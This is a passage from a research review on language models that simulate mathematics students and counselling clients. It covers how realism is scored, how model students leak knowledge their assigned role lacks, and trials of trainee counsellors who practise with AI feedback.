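Another experiment suggests that correctness is a poor guide to realism. Scarlatos and colleagues repeated the second round of training on Llama 3B, rewarding one measure at a time, and tested the results on a fifth of the test chats. Rewarding correctness alone raised the correctness score from 55.5% to 58.5%, but slightly lowered the scores for dialogue act, knowledge, meaning, wording and the tutor's response.

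### How far teachers agreed with the scores

Three people who had taught or tutored mathematics labelled 190 turns from 38 chats. For each turn, they saw the real reply and the replies from the plain prompt, the oracle and the best fine-tuned model. They knew which reply was real, but not which method produced each of the others.

| | Plain prompt | Oracle | Llama 8B, fine-tuned with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
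| Same act | 61.4% | 64.8% | 79.0% |
| Same correctness | 60.9% | 71.0% | 63.8% |
| Same error | 4.1% | 24.5% | 6.1% |
| Similar language (0 to 1) | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The fine-tuned model again did best on dialogue acts and language, while the oracle did best on correctness and errors. The error percentages seem to be based on only 49 wrong replies. The plain prompt matched two of these and the fine-tuned model matched three.

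The teachers' judgements agreed well with the automatic ones. Cohen's kappa was 0.73 for dialogue acts, 0.69 for correctness and 0.61 for errors, and the correlation for language was 0.74. The teachers agreed less with one another about dialogue acts (0.50), but only 20 turns had two raters.

Another reason for the lower kappa is that the teachers labelled 71 to 83% of turns as attempted answers, so they would often have agreed by chance. This also affects how the main scores should be read, because a simulated student who attempted an answer every time might have matched the real one about as often as the fine-tuned model did.

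The check shows that the programs label replies much as teachers do, but not how realistic the replies are, because the teachers compared each one with a single real reply instead of judging whether some student might have written it.

### Why nobody knows the best possible score

Imagine many students at the same point in the same chat, with the same history. Seventy per cent of them would attempt an answer and 30% would admit to being confused. A model that always attempts an answer will match a random student 70% of the time, and no model can do better. A perfect imitation, which attempts an answer 70% of the time and is confused the rest, will match less often:

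0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

Exact matching therefore rewards the safest guess over a faithful imitation, which probably explains some of the fine-tuned models' faults. In the test, these models always chose the most likely next word, and because most replies in the collection are three words or fewer, their replies were nearly always short. Choosing words at random according to their probabilities gave longer and more varied replies, but clearly lower scores. Someone who wants a varied group of simulated students might reasonably prefer the lower-scoring version.

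The best possible score is below 100%, but Scarlatos and colleagues don't know how far below. It is hard to find out because nobody can return a student to the same moment and see what else they might say. Having experienced tutors predict the replies would at least show how well people can do, but the study has no such comparison. Its scores are therefore better for ranking simulators than for judging how close any of them is to a real student. The correctness results show that even the rankings need checking against the overall mix of replies.

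The same problem affects a test by Yue, Mcglone and colleagues (2026) in *PeerMathDial*. They recorded groups of three or four children solving mathematics problems together at a summer camp. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a child's survey answers and the conversation so far, and had to predict which of 20 dialogue acts the child would use next. The models were right in 16 to 20 of 100 cases.

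Those scores are poor, even though low scores were likely with 20 categories and several children who might speak next. Simple acknowledgements such as "okay" made up about 12 to 16% of turns, depending on the type of student, so always predicting an acknowledgement would have scored nearly as well. Yue and colleagues accept that more than one act can be reasonable, but still see the result as evidence of a mismatch. With only 100 cases, the differences between the five models could easily be due to chance.

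### Adding what the student did before

Some of the uncertainty comes from knowing too little about the student. The Eedi test treats each chat in isolation, but a tutor who has worked with a student before has a better idea of what to expect. In *Who Am I?*, Duan, Huang and colleagues (2026), a team that includes all four researchers behind the Eedi test, used 1,775 chats from 670 students and records of the students' earlier answers. Their method summarises a student's last eight answers and last three chats in a profile of the student's skills, recurring mistakes and writing style. They trained one model to write profiles that help with prediction and another, Llama 3.1 8B, to write the student's replies from those profiles.

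| | Same act | Same correctness | Same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, best of four prompts on each measure | 49.5% | 46.6% | 10.5% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned without history | 58.6% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned with raw history | 60.2% | 47.9% | 11.1% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned with trained profiles | 64.4% | 51.6% | 14.9% |

Using a student's history improved predictions only slightly until the researchers trained the model that wrote the profiles. GPT-5.4 received some of that history in all four prompts, but it matched the student's actual dialogue act less often than a small fine-tuned model that received none. The two models predicted errors equally well. Fine-tuning on chats seems to teach a model more about how students talk than about which mistakes a particular student will make. Even the best method missed 85% of the mistakes, and Duan and colleagues also tested only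 single replies.

Records of one person's decisions may help more when there are many of them. In *StudentSim*, researchers at Microsoft trained a 4-billion-parameter model on many people's records, then fine-tuned a separate copy for each person. For chess, each copy had about 1,000 records of a player's moves and responses to guidance, and it predicted 51.5% of new moves. GPT-5.4 predicted 23.2% when its prompt included examples of the player's recent games.

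In mathematics, where each student had about 150 records, the gap nearly disappeared. Given four options, the fine-tuned models picked the same one as the student 63.8% of the time, compared with 61.2% for GPT-5.4 and 51.2% for the older GPT-4o. With only 15 students, the 2.6-point difference between the fine-tuned models and GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that fine-tuning was better. Choosing an option is also much easier than writing a message, because the model doesn't have to imitate how the student talks.

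### Comparing averages instead of single replies

Comparing simulated and real students as groups also allows for several possible replies. Perczel, Chow and Demszky did this in *TeachLM*, using data from Polygence, a company that Perczel and Chow help to run. Its tutors, most of whom have or are studying for advanced degrees, guide students one to one through projects that usually last four to six months. The company has more than 100,000 hours of these sessions.

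The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 Flash on student turns from many projects, with a project number in each prompt. Reusing a project's number later makes the model imitate that project's student. They also added a list of facts the student had revealed in the real sessions.

They then compared how much students talked and how many questions they asked. The prompted student in this table is Gemini 2.0 Flash without the extra training.

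| | Student's share of the words | Student's questions per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Real student, human tutor | 29.9% | 1.1 |
| Real student, GPT-4 tutor | 10.5% | 0.4 |
| Prompted student, GPT-4 tutor | 22.2% | 1.9 |

Real students talked very differently with human tutors than with GPT-4, so a simulated student that talked exactly like the students of human tutors would be unrealistic with an AI tutor. The prompted student talked too much and asked more than four times as many questions as real students did with GPT-4. Its share of the words was closer to that of students with human tutors, so it could wrongly seem realistic if compared with them.

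Fine-tuning moved these figures towards those of real students with GPT-4, which is encouraging because the training sessions all had human tutors. But the researchers chose the model version partly by how well it matched these same figures, so the match is weaker evidence than a match on a measure they hadn't used for the choice. The figures for real students with GPT-4 also come from a trial of an earlier product, whose users may have differed from the students in the training data.

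Averages like these don't penalise a simulated student for giving a different but equally plausible reply, but they also don't show whether a reply makes sense in context. A program that answered every tutor with a random message from a real student would almost match real students' average message length and number of questions, yet it would fail the Eedi test within a few turns.

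## Simulated students who know too much

Suppose a language model plays a third-grader who believes that a larger denominator makes a larger fraction. A teacher asks which is bigger, 1/3 or 1/8, and the simulated student picks 1/8, because 8 is more than 3. "Are you sure?" asks the teacher. "Oh wait," says the student, "eighths are smaller pieces, so it's 1/3." A child with this belief couldn't have learned that from the teacher's question, which contained no information about fractions. The model could have given the right answer from the start, and it switched to that answer at the first hint of a mistake.

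Competence leakage occurs when a simulated student shows knowledge or reasoning that it should lack, given its role. The Eedi test would often miss this because it scores only single replies.

Simulated students can keep to their assigned knowledge in most replies. ETS, a US testing organisation, gave this misconception to a simulated third-grader called Neil, and 28 educators tried to teach him to compare fractions. The researchers judged that 93.3% of his replies fitted his knowledge profile, which lists what he understands and what he gets wrong. At that rate, a conversation with 20 replies would contain one or two that don't fit. Even one may spoil the exercise if it comes while the teacher is still working out what Neil thinks.

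### Sorting the leaks

*Too Smart for Its Own Good* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied three other simulated children that teachers had practised with. Cecilia, a first-grader, adds by drawing circles and counting on from whichever number comes first. Raphael, a third-grader, always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, so he thinks 325 − 74 is 351. Caleb, a fifth-grader, thinks he has to compare all five properties of a mystery powder before he can identify it. GPT-4o played Cecilia, and GPT-5.3-chat played the two boys.

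Human annotators had already marked the replies that broke a child's profile. Xu and colleagues sorted these violations by type:

- **Knowledge leakage** is knowing or working out too much. Asked how many apples remain when 30 are taken from 325, Raphael should say 315, but the model said 295.
- **Metacognition leakage** is noticing a mistake, or learning from the teacher, when the profile rules this out. In one example, Raphael says he went wrong by subtracting the smaller digit each time.
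- **Under-competence** is the opposite fault. Raphael says "I don't know" to 120 − 70, although his method gives an answer (150).

Four LLM judges did the sorting. At least three agreed in 78% of cases, and the researchers settled the rest by hand.

The 130 transcripts contain 3,339 student turns and 488 violations, or about 15 violations for every 100 turns. Xu and colleagues chose only transcripts with at least one violation, so this isn't a general rate. Knowledge leakage made up 67% of the violations for Raphael, 55% for Caleb and 37% for Cecilia. Metacognition leakage made up another 8 to 12%.

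The paper calls over-competence, which covers both kinds of leakage, the main form of violation in all three scenarios, but the two kinds together make up at most 44% of Cecilia's violations. Her profile also has rules about wording, such as saying "That is too many" when a sum is above 20, and the model can break one of these without showing that it knows too much.

### Replaying the leaks

Xu and colleagues then asked five model configurations the teacher's questions that had led to some of Raphael's and Caleb's leaks, three times each. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat broke the profile again, depending on what it received besides the profile and the question.

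| What the model received | Raphael | Caleb |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The earlier conversation, in the system prompt | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| The earlier conversation, as ordinary messages | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new conversation, with the model writing all the student's replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

In four of the five configurations, violations were least common when the question was asked on its own. A developer who tests a simulated student with isolated questions will therefore probably underestimate the problem. The samples are small, though. Judging by the percentages, there were only 20 cases for Raphael and 17 for Caleb.

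Some of the increase may come from leaks earlier in the conversation. Raphael's transcripts contain about five violations each, so the model was sometimes continuing a conversation in which he had already shown too much knowledge. This would explain why he leaked less when the model wrote its own side from the start.

More capable models generally leaked less. The comparison makes GPT-5.3-chat look worse than an equally good model would, because the questions were chosen from cases in which GPT-5.3-chat had already failed.

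Greater reasoning effort didn't consistently help. GPT-5.5 leaked slightly less with high effort than with none on isolated questions, but slightly more in all three kinds of conversation. Xu and colleagues don't establish why, but extra reasoning may make the model more likely to work out the correct answer, which it then has to keep out of Raphael's reply.

### Changing an answer for the right reason

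A student who never gave up a misconception would be unrealistic too. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) tested simulated students for "misconception faithfulness", which means changing their answers only when the teacher addresses the actual misunderstanding.

Each test starts with a mathematics problem and a wrong answer that has a known cause. For example, a student might get 2/6 for 1/2 + 1/4 by adding the numerators and denominators separately. The teacher then gives one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addresses this mistake, perhaps by mentioning a common denominator. Misaligned feedback addresses a mistake the student hasn't made. Generic feedback is always "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

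The measure is the Selective Flip Score:

score = T − (M + G) / 2

T, M and G are the shares of cases in which the student switches to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. The score is 1 if the student always switches after targeted feedback and never after the other two kinds, and 0 if the student switches equally often after all three. These are the results on arithmetic problems with the basic prompt.

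| | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 80B Instruct | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

Results were similar on multiple-choice questions from Eedi. Telling the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant to their approach to the problem barely helped, and no score exceeded 0.14.

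In one case, the student had answered 13 to the problem |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution. The teacher's misaligned feedback was about splitting up the expression inside the bars. The simulated student replied that it had forgotten absolute values can't be negative, which the teacher hadn't mentioned. The model had apparently solved the problem again and presented the result as a response to the teacher.

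However, the models had little to be faithful to, because the prompt told them to believe a wrong answer without telling them which misconception had produced it. Do and colleagues partly dealt with this by having the models explain their answers before receiving feedback. Several of the stronger models gave explanations that fitted the misconception, then abandoned it anyway.

The study also has no figures for real students. Some children would correct a careless slip after hearing only that they were wrong, and many would stay confused after a good explanation, so a realistic score is probably well below 1. Still, children who had misunderstood something seem very unlikely to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after generic feedback.

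Do and colleagues report that more capable models were less selective, whereas Xu and colleagues found that they generally leaked less. Part of Do and colleagues' result follows from their method. They measure capability by the switching rate after generic feedback, and their selectivity score subtracts half of that rate, so capability and selectivity would tend to move in opposite directions anyway. The prompts also differed. Do and colleagues' prompt left the models free to solve the problem, while Raphael's profile spells out his method and says he won't learn a new one. A more capable model may be better at following such instructions.

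### What training improved

Do and colleagues then fine-tuned the two smallest models on replies written by GPT-4o-mini. The student in these replies corrected the answer only after targeted feedback, and otherwise defended it, kept it or sounded confused. Fine-tuning raised the arithmetic score by 0.56 for Qwen3 4B and 0.45 for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains were 0.25 and 0.09 on the Eedi questions, where the misconceptions are harder to tell apart.

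A further round of reinforcement learning rewarded the models for switching after targeted feedback and penalised them for switching after the other two kinds. This training improved the scores more consistently than direct preference optimisation (DPO) did. Models trained on one dataset also improved on the other, so they had learned more than a list of particular mistakes.

The training shows that models can learn to respond selectively, but it isn't evidence that they respond as children do, because the researchers decided in advance how a good simulated student should behave and GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples.

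### Josh, before and after

In *Developing Authentic Simulated Learners for Mathematics Teacher Learning* (Cao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), 15 trainee teachers each talked five times to "Josh", a simulated fifth-grader looking for a fraction between 2/3 and 7/8, for a total of 1,438 turns. Although the prompt for this first version included examples, trainees complained that Josh was sometimes "talking too much" or "being too smart", which made it harder to draw out his thinking.

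Two researchers read a fifth of the conversations and picked out 40 exchanges in which Josh seemed inauthentic. Cao and colleagues then built three new versions and had each one reply to the same 40 teacher messages:

- In the multi-agent version, one copy of GPT-4o drafts a reply, another criticises it and a third revises it.
- The fine-tuned version is GPT-4.1 trained on 1,296 student messages and remarks, most of them from chats with an AI tutor at Khan Academy.
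- The DPO version is GPT-4.1 trained on 150 pairs of worse and better replies, which other models produced by criticising and revising drafts.

All three methods did significantly better than the first version, both in what Josh knew and in how he talked. But the comparison used only replies that had already failed, so rerunning the first version, which the study didn't do, would probably have improved the results somewhat too. When Cao and colleagues added 40 exchanges that had seemed authentic the first time, the DPO version had the highest scores, but the three methods didn't differ significantly.

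Interviews with five trainees and three education researchers showed clearer differences. The fine-tuned Josh gave short answers, like a student who "isn't super into it", as one trainee put it. These answers prompted open questions such as "How did you do it?", but two people found them demotivating. The other two versions explained more of their reasoning, which gave teachers more to ask about. They also often said "I don't know", sometimes about things Josh had already shown he knew. Most participants preferred the DPO version, though they disagreed about which version was the most authentic.

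### What experienced teachers noticed

In *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners* (2025), Martynova, Macina and colleagues interviewed 12 teachers who had tutored simulated sixth-graders for the MathDial dataset. GPT-3.5 played the students, with instructions to believe a wrong solution. Teachers rated 79% of the 2,861 conversations in the full dataset as typical of a sixth-grader.

The conversations teachers found untypical were longer, and only 43% of them cleared up the student's confusion, compared with 83% of the typical ones. Teachers therefore found students who stayed stuck less believable than students who caught on. Some of the stuck students repeated themselves, a complaint in 51 of the 377 written comments.

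In the interviews, the teachers were more critical. Eight said the simulated students showed little emotion, and eight said that some of their own students give up or go quiet, which the simulated ones never did. One teacher said, "There was always a reattempt." The simulated students' knowledge sometimes jumped ahead instead of building up gradually, and some agreed too readily that they were wrong. The simulated students also wrote 68% of the words, while students in comparable human conversations contribute 12 to 34%.

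Teachers' ratings are probably a poor way to detect when a simulated student knows too much. A teacher who has just explained something expects the student to improve, and can't tell whether the explanation caused the improvement. The students' contradictions are ambiguous too. Two-thirds of the teachers said the simulated students sometimes lost track of the conversation, but just as many said real students do.

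### Stating what the student knows

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, argue that designers need to state what a simulated student knows, what causes its mistakes, and whether and how this changes. They start from a problem they call the competence paradox, in which developers train models to be broadly capable and then ask them to be partly ignorant. A model playing a student who doesn't understand fractions still has that knowledge, so something has to limit how much of it the model uses.

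Stating the misconception explicitly also makes the simulation testable. If Neil thinks larger denominators make larger fractions, he should say that 1/8 is larger than 1/3 and 2/9 is larger than 2/5, however the teacher words the question. He should still compare 5/7 and 3/7 correctly, because his misconception doesn't affect fractions with the same denominator. A prompt that only says to act like a struggling student can't be tested this way, because almost any answer fits it.

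Yuan and colleagues propose five levels of detail. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | What the designer specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Nothing definite | "Act like a third-grader" |
| E1 | Fixed limits on knowledge | Neil can't compare fractions with different denominators |
| E2 | A record of progress that changes what the student can do | He can do so after completing a certain lesson |
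| E3 | Misconceptions that produce the mistakes | He compares denominators as if they were whole numbers |
| E4 | Knowledge and learning matched to data from real students | He gives up the belief about as often as real children do |

The paper reports no experiments, and the evidence from Raphael suggests that a clear statement isn't enough. His profile lists what he knows, how he subtracts and how he reacts to teaching, which made leaks easy to identify, but the model playing him still leaked.

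Taking some decisions away from the model that writes the replies may be more reliable. In MATHVC, Yuan and colleagues' simulated classroom, a program keeps a list of what each student understands about the problem and rejects replies that go beyond it. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) describes MalruleLib, a library that turns known misconceptions into procedures a computer can run. A program could apply Raphael's rule to 325 − 30 and get 315, and the model would only have to put the answer into a child's words. This would be harder to do for Caleb, whose misconception is about how to investigate.

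*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) suggests having a second model estimate how likely a person with the student's background is to know something, and accept a reply with that probability. This would allow for differences between students, but it depends on the second model's estimates being accurate.

Designers also need to check how a simulated student behaves, since its description of itself can be misleading. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, had five models play students with traits related to ADHD. Over nine turns of free conversation, the students' answers to a questionnaire about themselves stayed stable, but fewer of the traits appeared in what they said, according to LLM judges. Fixed questions about lessons, group work and homework reduced this drift by up to 97%, perhaps partly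 because they gave the students repeated chances to show the traits.

### When a rough simulation is enough

Dasey argues in *Fake Education Might Be the Best Teacher* that plausible students are enough for many purposes, including teacher training, if they help teachers recognise common situations and practise responding. Some evidence supports this. In GPTeach, teaching assistants practise with simulated programming students, who sometimes solved the code too quickly. Yuan and colleagues say the tool was still valuable, mainly because assistants could experience the social pressure of teaching without risk to a real student.

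In *EducaSim*, Mohne, Demszky and colleagues (2026) offered a simulated class to 1,300 volunteer programming teachers, who used it for 254 sessions in two weeks. Each session cost 5 to 10 US cents. In one exercise, the simulated students were too shy to speak. One teacher got no reply on the first attempt, read the program's feedback, tried again with a more personal approach and got several replies. Another said the silence was just like last year's class, but not like this year's. The teachers who commented were mostly positive, but using the tool and commenting were both optional, so less satisfied teachers may not have taken part.

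A simulated student who knows too much does little harm when a teacher is practising how to get a quiet class to talk. It does much more harm when the teacher is practising how to diagnose a misconception, because the misconception may disappear before the teacher finds it. Yuan and colleagues warn that a student who masters a difficult idea after a simple hint could teach trainees to rely on simple hints, and an AI tutor trained on such students could learn to do the same.

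Rough simulations can also work because their designers have limited the model in the one respect that matters. In HypoCompass, people learn debugging by helping a simulated student whose program contains a bug. The model may write code, but it isn't allowed to suggest what is wrong, so the human has to work that out. Yuan and colleagues report that people who used it improved by 12% on a debugging test compared with a control group. By contrast, Cao and colleagues and Mohne and colleagues didn't test whether their trainees taught real students any better.

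## Trainee counsellors who practise on simulated clients

Unlike the studies of trainee teachers, research on trainee counsellors has measured how practice changes what trainees do. In the largest study, trainees who only practised became less empathetic, while those who also received feedback from an AI did not. But the final test used another simulated client, so it doesn't show how the trainees would have treated a real person.

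Three questions about simulated clients are separate: whether they seem real, whether trainees treat them as they would treat people, and whether practising on them makes trainees better with real clients. A trainee could learn nothing from a client they find completely convincing, or learn a lot from one that is obviously a machine.

### Counselling a classmate and counselling a model

*Comparing Human Role-Players and LLM-Simulated Clients in Online Counselling Training* (Rudolph, Steigerwald and Albrecht, 2025) compares 64 text chats in which a social-work student played the client with 74 in which a language model did. The model was a compressed version of Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from Mistral. Both kinds of client worked in German from the same case studies, and their chats averaged 38 and 39 messages respectively.

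A classifier then labelled each sentence by its function. The table shows some of the shares, separately for clients and counsellors.

| | Student as client | Model as client |
|---|---|---|
| Client: explaining the problem | 59.1% | 45.5% |
| Client: looking for solutions | 10.7% | 17.6% |
| Client: saying goodbye and other closing formalities | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| Counsellor: reflecting on or clarifying facts | 26.1% | 36.4% |
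| Counsellor: steering the conversation | 23.2% | 12.2% |
| Counsellor: helping to solve the problem | 17.6% | 18.6% |

The simulated clients spent less of the conversation on the problem. Rudolph and colleagues think this is because the model readily disclosed whatever its prompt contained and then moved on to solutions. The simulated clients with depression in PSI-Bench also moved on too early.

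People played the counsellor in both sets of chats. They spent about as much of the chat on problem-solving whether the client was a person or a model, but only half as much on steering the conversation when it was a model. Steering includes messages about the time limit or about taking turns to write. A model writes only when it is its turn, so there is less to manage, and a trainee who practises only on models gets less experience of steering.

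Some of the rise in factual reflection follows automatically, because the shares have to add up to 100%. If the counsellors had cut down on steering and kept everything else in the same proportions, factual reflection would have risen to about 30%:

26.1 × (100 − 12.2) / (100 − 23.2) ≈ 29.8

It rose to 36.4%, so the counsellors probably concentrated more on facts with the model. They also asked human clients more detailed follow-up questions, such as "How did he join your circle of friends?"

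The study didn't assign students to the two kinds of client at random. Some of those who counselled the model came from a different university, and they used a different chat platform. The paper calls several of the differences significant without reporting a statistical test. The human clients were students playing a part, so the results show how trainees' behaviour differs between a model and a classmate. Trainees might behave differently with a real client.

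### What experienced therapists noticed

In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Simulated Psychotherapy Client Interactions* (2025), Cabrera Lozoya, Conway and colleagues had 16 professionals, most of them clinical psychologists, talk to two clients played by GPT-4. "Alice" had an anxiety disorder and "Luke" had depression. The 29 sessions lasted 43 minutes on average.

The ratings were mostly favourable. Fourteen of the 15 professionals who talked to Alice found her story coherent and convincing for someone with anxiety. About three-quarters thought her session was realistic, and more than two-thirds thought Luke's was. But 11 of 15 found Alice too robotic, and 9 of 14 said the same of Luke. For example, when one therapist offered Luke reassurance, he replied that he didn't understand the question.

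One therapist called the simulated client, Luke, "overly compliant", while another said he resisted help much as a real depressed client would.

Cabrera Lozoya and colleagues also compared the sessions with 89 from an online mental health service in Australia, 42 related to anxiety and 47 to depression. They used LIWC, a program that counts words in categories such as family or sadness. Seven of the 17 comparisons showed a significant difference. Alice's sessions contained fewer negations, such as "no" and "not", and more words for family and negative emotions. Luke's contained more words for negative emotions, feeling, health and illness.

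The differences in subject matter are poor evidence against the simulation. Luke's role card included an ankle injury, which he kept bringing up, and Alice's included her mother and children. A real person with an injured ankle would also talk about health more than dozens of other people do on average. The shortage of negations is stronger evidence, because it fits the complaint about compliance. The published test statistics imply a large gap, about 1.2 standard deviations.

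The simulated clients may still have differed from the human ones in the ten categories without a significant difference. The researchers chose sample sizes that could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more, and their correction for multiple tests made smaller differences even harder to detect. The tests also treated 15 sessions with Alice as coming from 15 different clients.

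### Practice with and without feedback

Favourable ratings from therapists can't show whether trainees learn anything. Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* with 94 novices in the United States and Britain. Most had studied psychology, social work, nursing or counselling, and all had less than a year of experience.

The novices used CARE, a training website with simulated clients and AI feedback. GPT-4o played the clients, following rules that counsellors had written with Roleplay-doh to make the clients less cooperative. In one 75-minute session, each novice had a 10-minute text chat with one client, practised with a second for 20 minutes, and had another 10-minute chat with a third. The first and last chats were tests.

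During the practice chat, a randomly chosen group could also read feedback on each message they sent. The feedback came from Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned on comments by counselling experts. It pointed out strengths and weaknesses, explained the aim at that point in the conversation, and suggested a different reply.

Classifiers then estimated the share of each novice's messages that contained strong empathy, a strong reflection (which says back to clients something they have expressed), a strong question or a poor suggestion. The table shows how these shares changed between the two tests, in percentage points, with effect sizes in brackets.

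| | Practice alone | Practice with feedback | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 (−0.52) | +5.4 (0.23) | 15.0 (0.72) |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 (0.18) | +3.7 (0.32) | 2.3 (0.20) |
| Strong questions | +2.4 (0.12) | +6.6 (0.36) | 4.1 (0.22) |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 (−0.39) | −5.5 (−0.28) | 0.4 (0.02) |

Feedback made a clear difference to empathy (p = 0.001). The paper also concludes that practice with feedback improved reflections and questions, but the evidence for this is weak. Neither gain (p = 0.034 and p = 0.018) was significant after the paper's own correction for multiple comparisons, and neither skill improved significantly more with feedback than without it.

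The study also does not prove that practice alone damages empathy. Everyone met the same three clients in the same order, and the last one was less open about her emotions, which gave trainees less to empathise with. People who had spent the 20 minutes reading a magazine might have shown the same decline, but the study had no such group. The comparison between the study's two groups is more reliable because both faced the same client at the end.

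Another problem is that the feedback model and the classifiers were trained on the same expert comments. Novices who saw more examples of strong empathy during practice scored higher on empathy afterwards. The feedback therefore worked, but the novices may partly have learned a style of writing that the classifier recognises. Ratings from counsellors who didn't know which novices had received feedback would be a better test.

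The novices did not judge their own skills accurately. Those who practised alone became more confident in listening and exploring feelings, by 0.36 points on a scale from 0 to 7 (an effect size of 0.44), while their measured empathy fell. They also kept thinking of counselling as giving advice. After the last chat, 48% of them listed suggestions among the things they had done well, compared with 14% of those who received feedback.

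At least 88 of the 94 participants rated each client's authenticity at 5 or more out of 7. One participant objected that the clients kept politely refusing advice, saying that after three or four attempts most real people would call the advice a great idea just to end the discussion.

### Why a client should react to empathy

Louie and colleagues attribute the decline in empathy partly to how the simulated clients responded. The clients had instructions to be sceptical of suggestions, so novices soon saw that advice wasn't working, and poor suggestions fell equally in both groups. But the clients reacted the same way whether or not a message was empathetic. Suppose a client says he spent Christmas alone. One trainee replies that this sounds painful, and another asks how many brothers he has. If both get the same guarded answer, it gives the first trainee no reason to keep showing sympathy.

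One rule required clients to respond hesitantly to encouraging words and to doubt their significance. This may have made things worse, because a trainee could easily conclude from such a client that warmth doesn't help.

This explanation fits the results, but the study didn't test it. Testing it would require comparing these clients with ones that open up when the trainee shows empathy. Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore (2025), in *Scaffolding Empathy*, built a simulated client with an alcohol problem that could be adapted for such a comparison. After every message from the trainee, the system updates four aspects of the client's state of mind, including confidence in resisting cravings and awareness of the problem. Trainees can later see how their messages changed each aspect. Counsellors and students found the system usable and satisfying, but this second study didn't measure whether their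 skills improved.

A more responsive client might still not be enough. The real clients that Chen and colleagues studied reacted only slightly to their therapist's empathy, and a trainee would hardly notice that in a 20-minute chat. Trainees could therefore learn little from a perfectly realistic client, and designers may have to either exaggerate the client's reactions or add feedback. Louie and colleagues favour feedback because they think a client's reactions can discourage a bad habit, but trainees need explicit suggestions to replace it with a good one.

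*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (2026), a larger experiment by Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, also found that feedback helps. In it, 968 people offered support to a language model that described personal or workplace troubles. People reported feeling empathy but often failed to express it, and personalised feedback from an AI coach helped them do so without making everyone's replies sound the same.

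Feedback can also discourage people. One novice in the CARE study received suggestions for improving six of seven replies and concluded that "nothing's ever going to be right for this AI". Another, who had worked with people with addictions, thought the safety of the client's children should have taken priority over the empathy that the feedback recommended.

### A trial that randomises every session

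CARE was next tested in a course for doctoral students. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) followed 25 students for five weeks. The students now spoke to the simulated clients instead of typing.

The trial was micro-randomised, so each time a student finished practising, the program picked one of four review activities at random, with equal probability and regardless of what the student had received before. The activities differed in whether the student got AI feedback and whether they reflected on the whole session or on particular messages. An ordinary trial would have put each student in one group for the whole course, and 25 students are too few for that to reveal much.

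For example, a student might get feedback on Monday and none on Thursday, while a classmate gets the reverse. Over many sessions, the researchers can estimate the average immediate effect of one activity compared with another, across students and occasions. The students practised 171 times, with a median of seven random assignments each. Everyone practised on simulated clients, so the trial compares ways of reviewing practice and can't show the effect of the practice itself.

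Students rated how much they had learned on a scale from 1 to 7. The baseline in the table, reflection on the whole session without feedback, had an average rating of 4.61.

| | Difference from baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Particular messages, no feedback | −0.55 | −2.18 to 1.08 |
| Whole session, with feedback | +0.05 | −0.91 to 1.02 |
| Particular messages, with feedback | +1.29 | 0.29 to 2.29 |

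Only the version that combined feedback with reflection on particular messages was rated significantly above the baseline. In this version, students compared their own reply with the AI's alternative, considered how the client might have reacted to it, and wrote a new reply. They changed their original reply in 15 of 17 cases, mixing their own words with the AI's in 10 and copying the AI's version in 5. Without feedback, they changed their reply in only 5 of 10 cases.

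According to the abstract, this combination significantly outperformed all the others, but the published intervals compare it only with the baseline, whole-session reflection. A software fault affected 48% of the sessions assigned to that baseline, which meant students didn't always see the questions. They completed the exercise in only 1 of 48 sessions, so the comparison was largely between doing a review and doing nothing. The main analysis left out the affected sessions. Including them reduced the estimated benefit to 1.00, which was still significant. Students also rated only 91 of the 171 sessions, and those who disliked an activity may have been less likely to rate it.

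The classifiers detected no matching improvement in skill. In the session after the review that students rated highest, the share of their messages with a strong question fell by about 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 25), while empathy and reflections didn't change significantly. Louie and colleagues suggest that students may have been trying other approaches that the classifiers don't score highly, which is possible because the course had moved on from basic listening to problems such as repairing a damaged relationship with a client. The fall could also be due to chance, since there were three comparisons for each of four skills. Either way, the trial doesn't show that feedback improves trainees' questions.

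The students were less satisfied than the novices in the first study. Converse, Louie and colleagues (2026), in *Classroom Integration of AI-Simulated Patients and Automated Feedback in Doctoral Psychotherapy Training*, surveyed the same 25 students, and 14 thought the clients weren't realistic enough. Twenty said the system failed to detect pauses in their speech, and 13 complained of limited emotional expression.

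These students also practised by recording replies to short videos of actors. They rated the videos higher than the simulated clients for letting them learn from mistakes (4.5 against 3.2 out of 7), but not significantly higher for immersion or for building a relationship with the client. They liked that the client in CARE replied to them, but they had enough concerns that the instructors made CARE optional in the second week.

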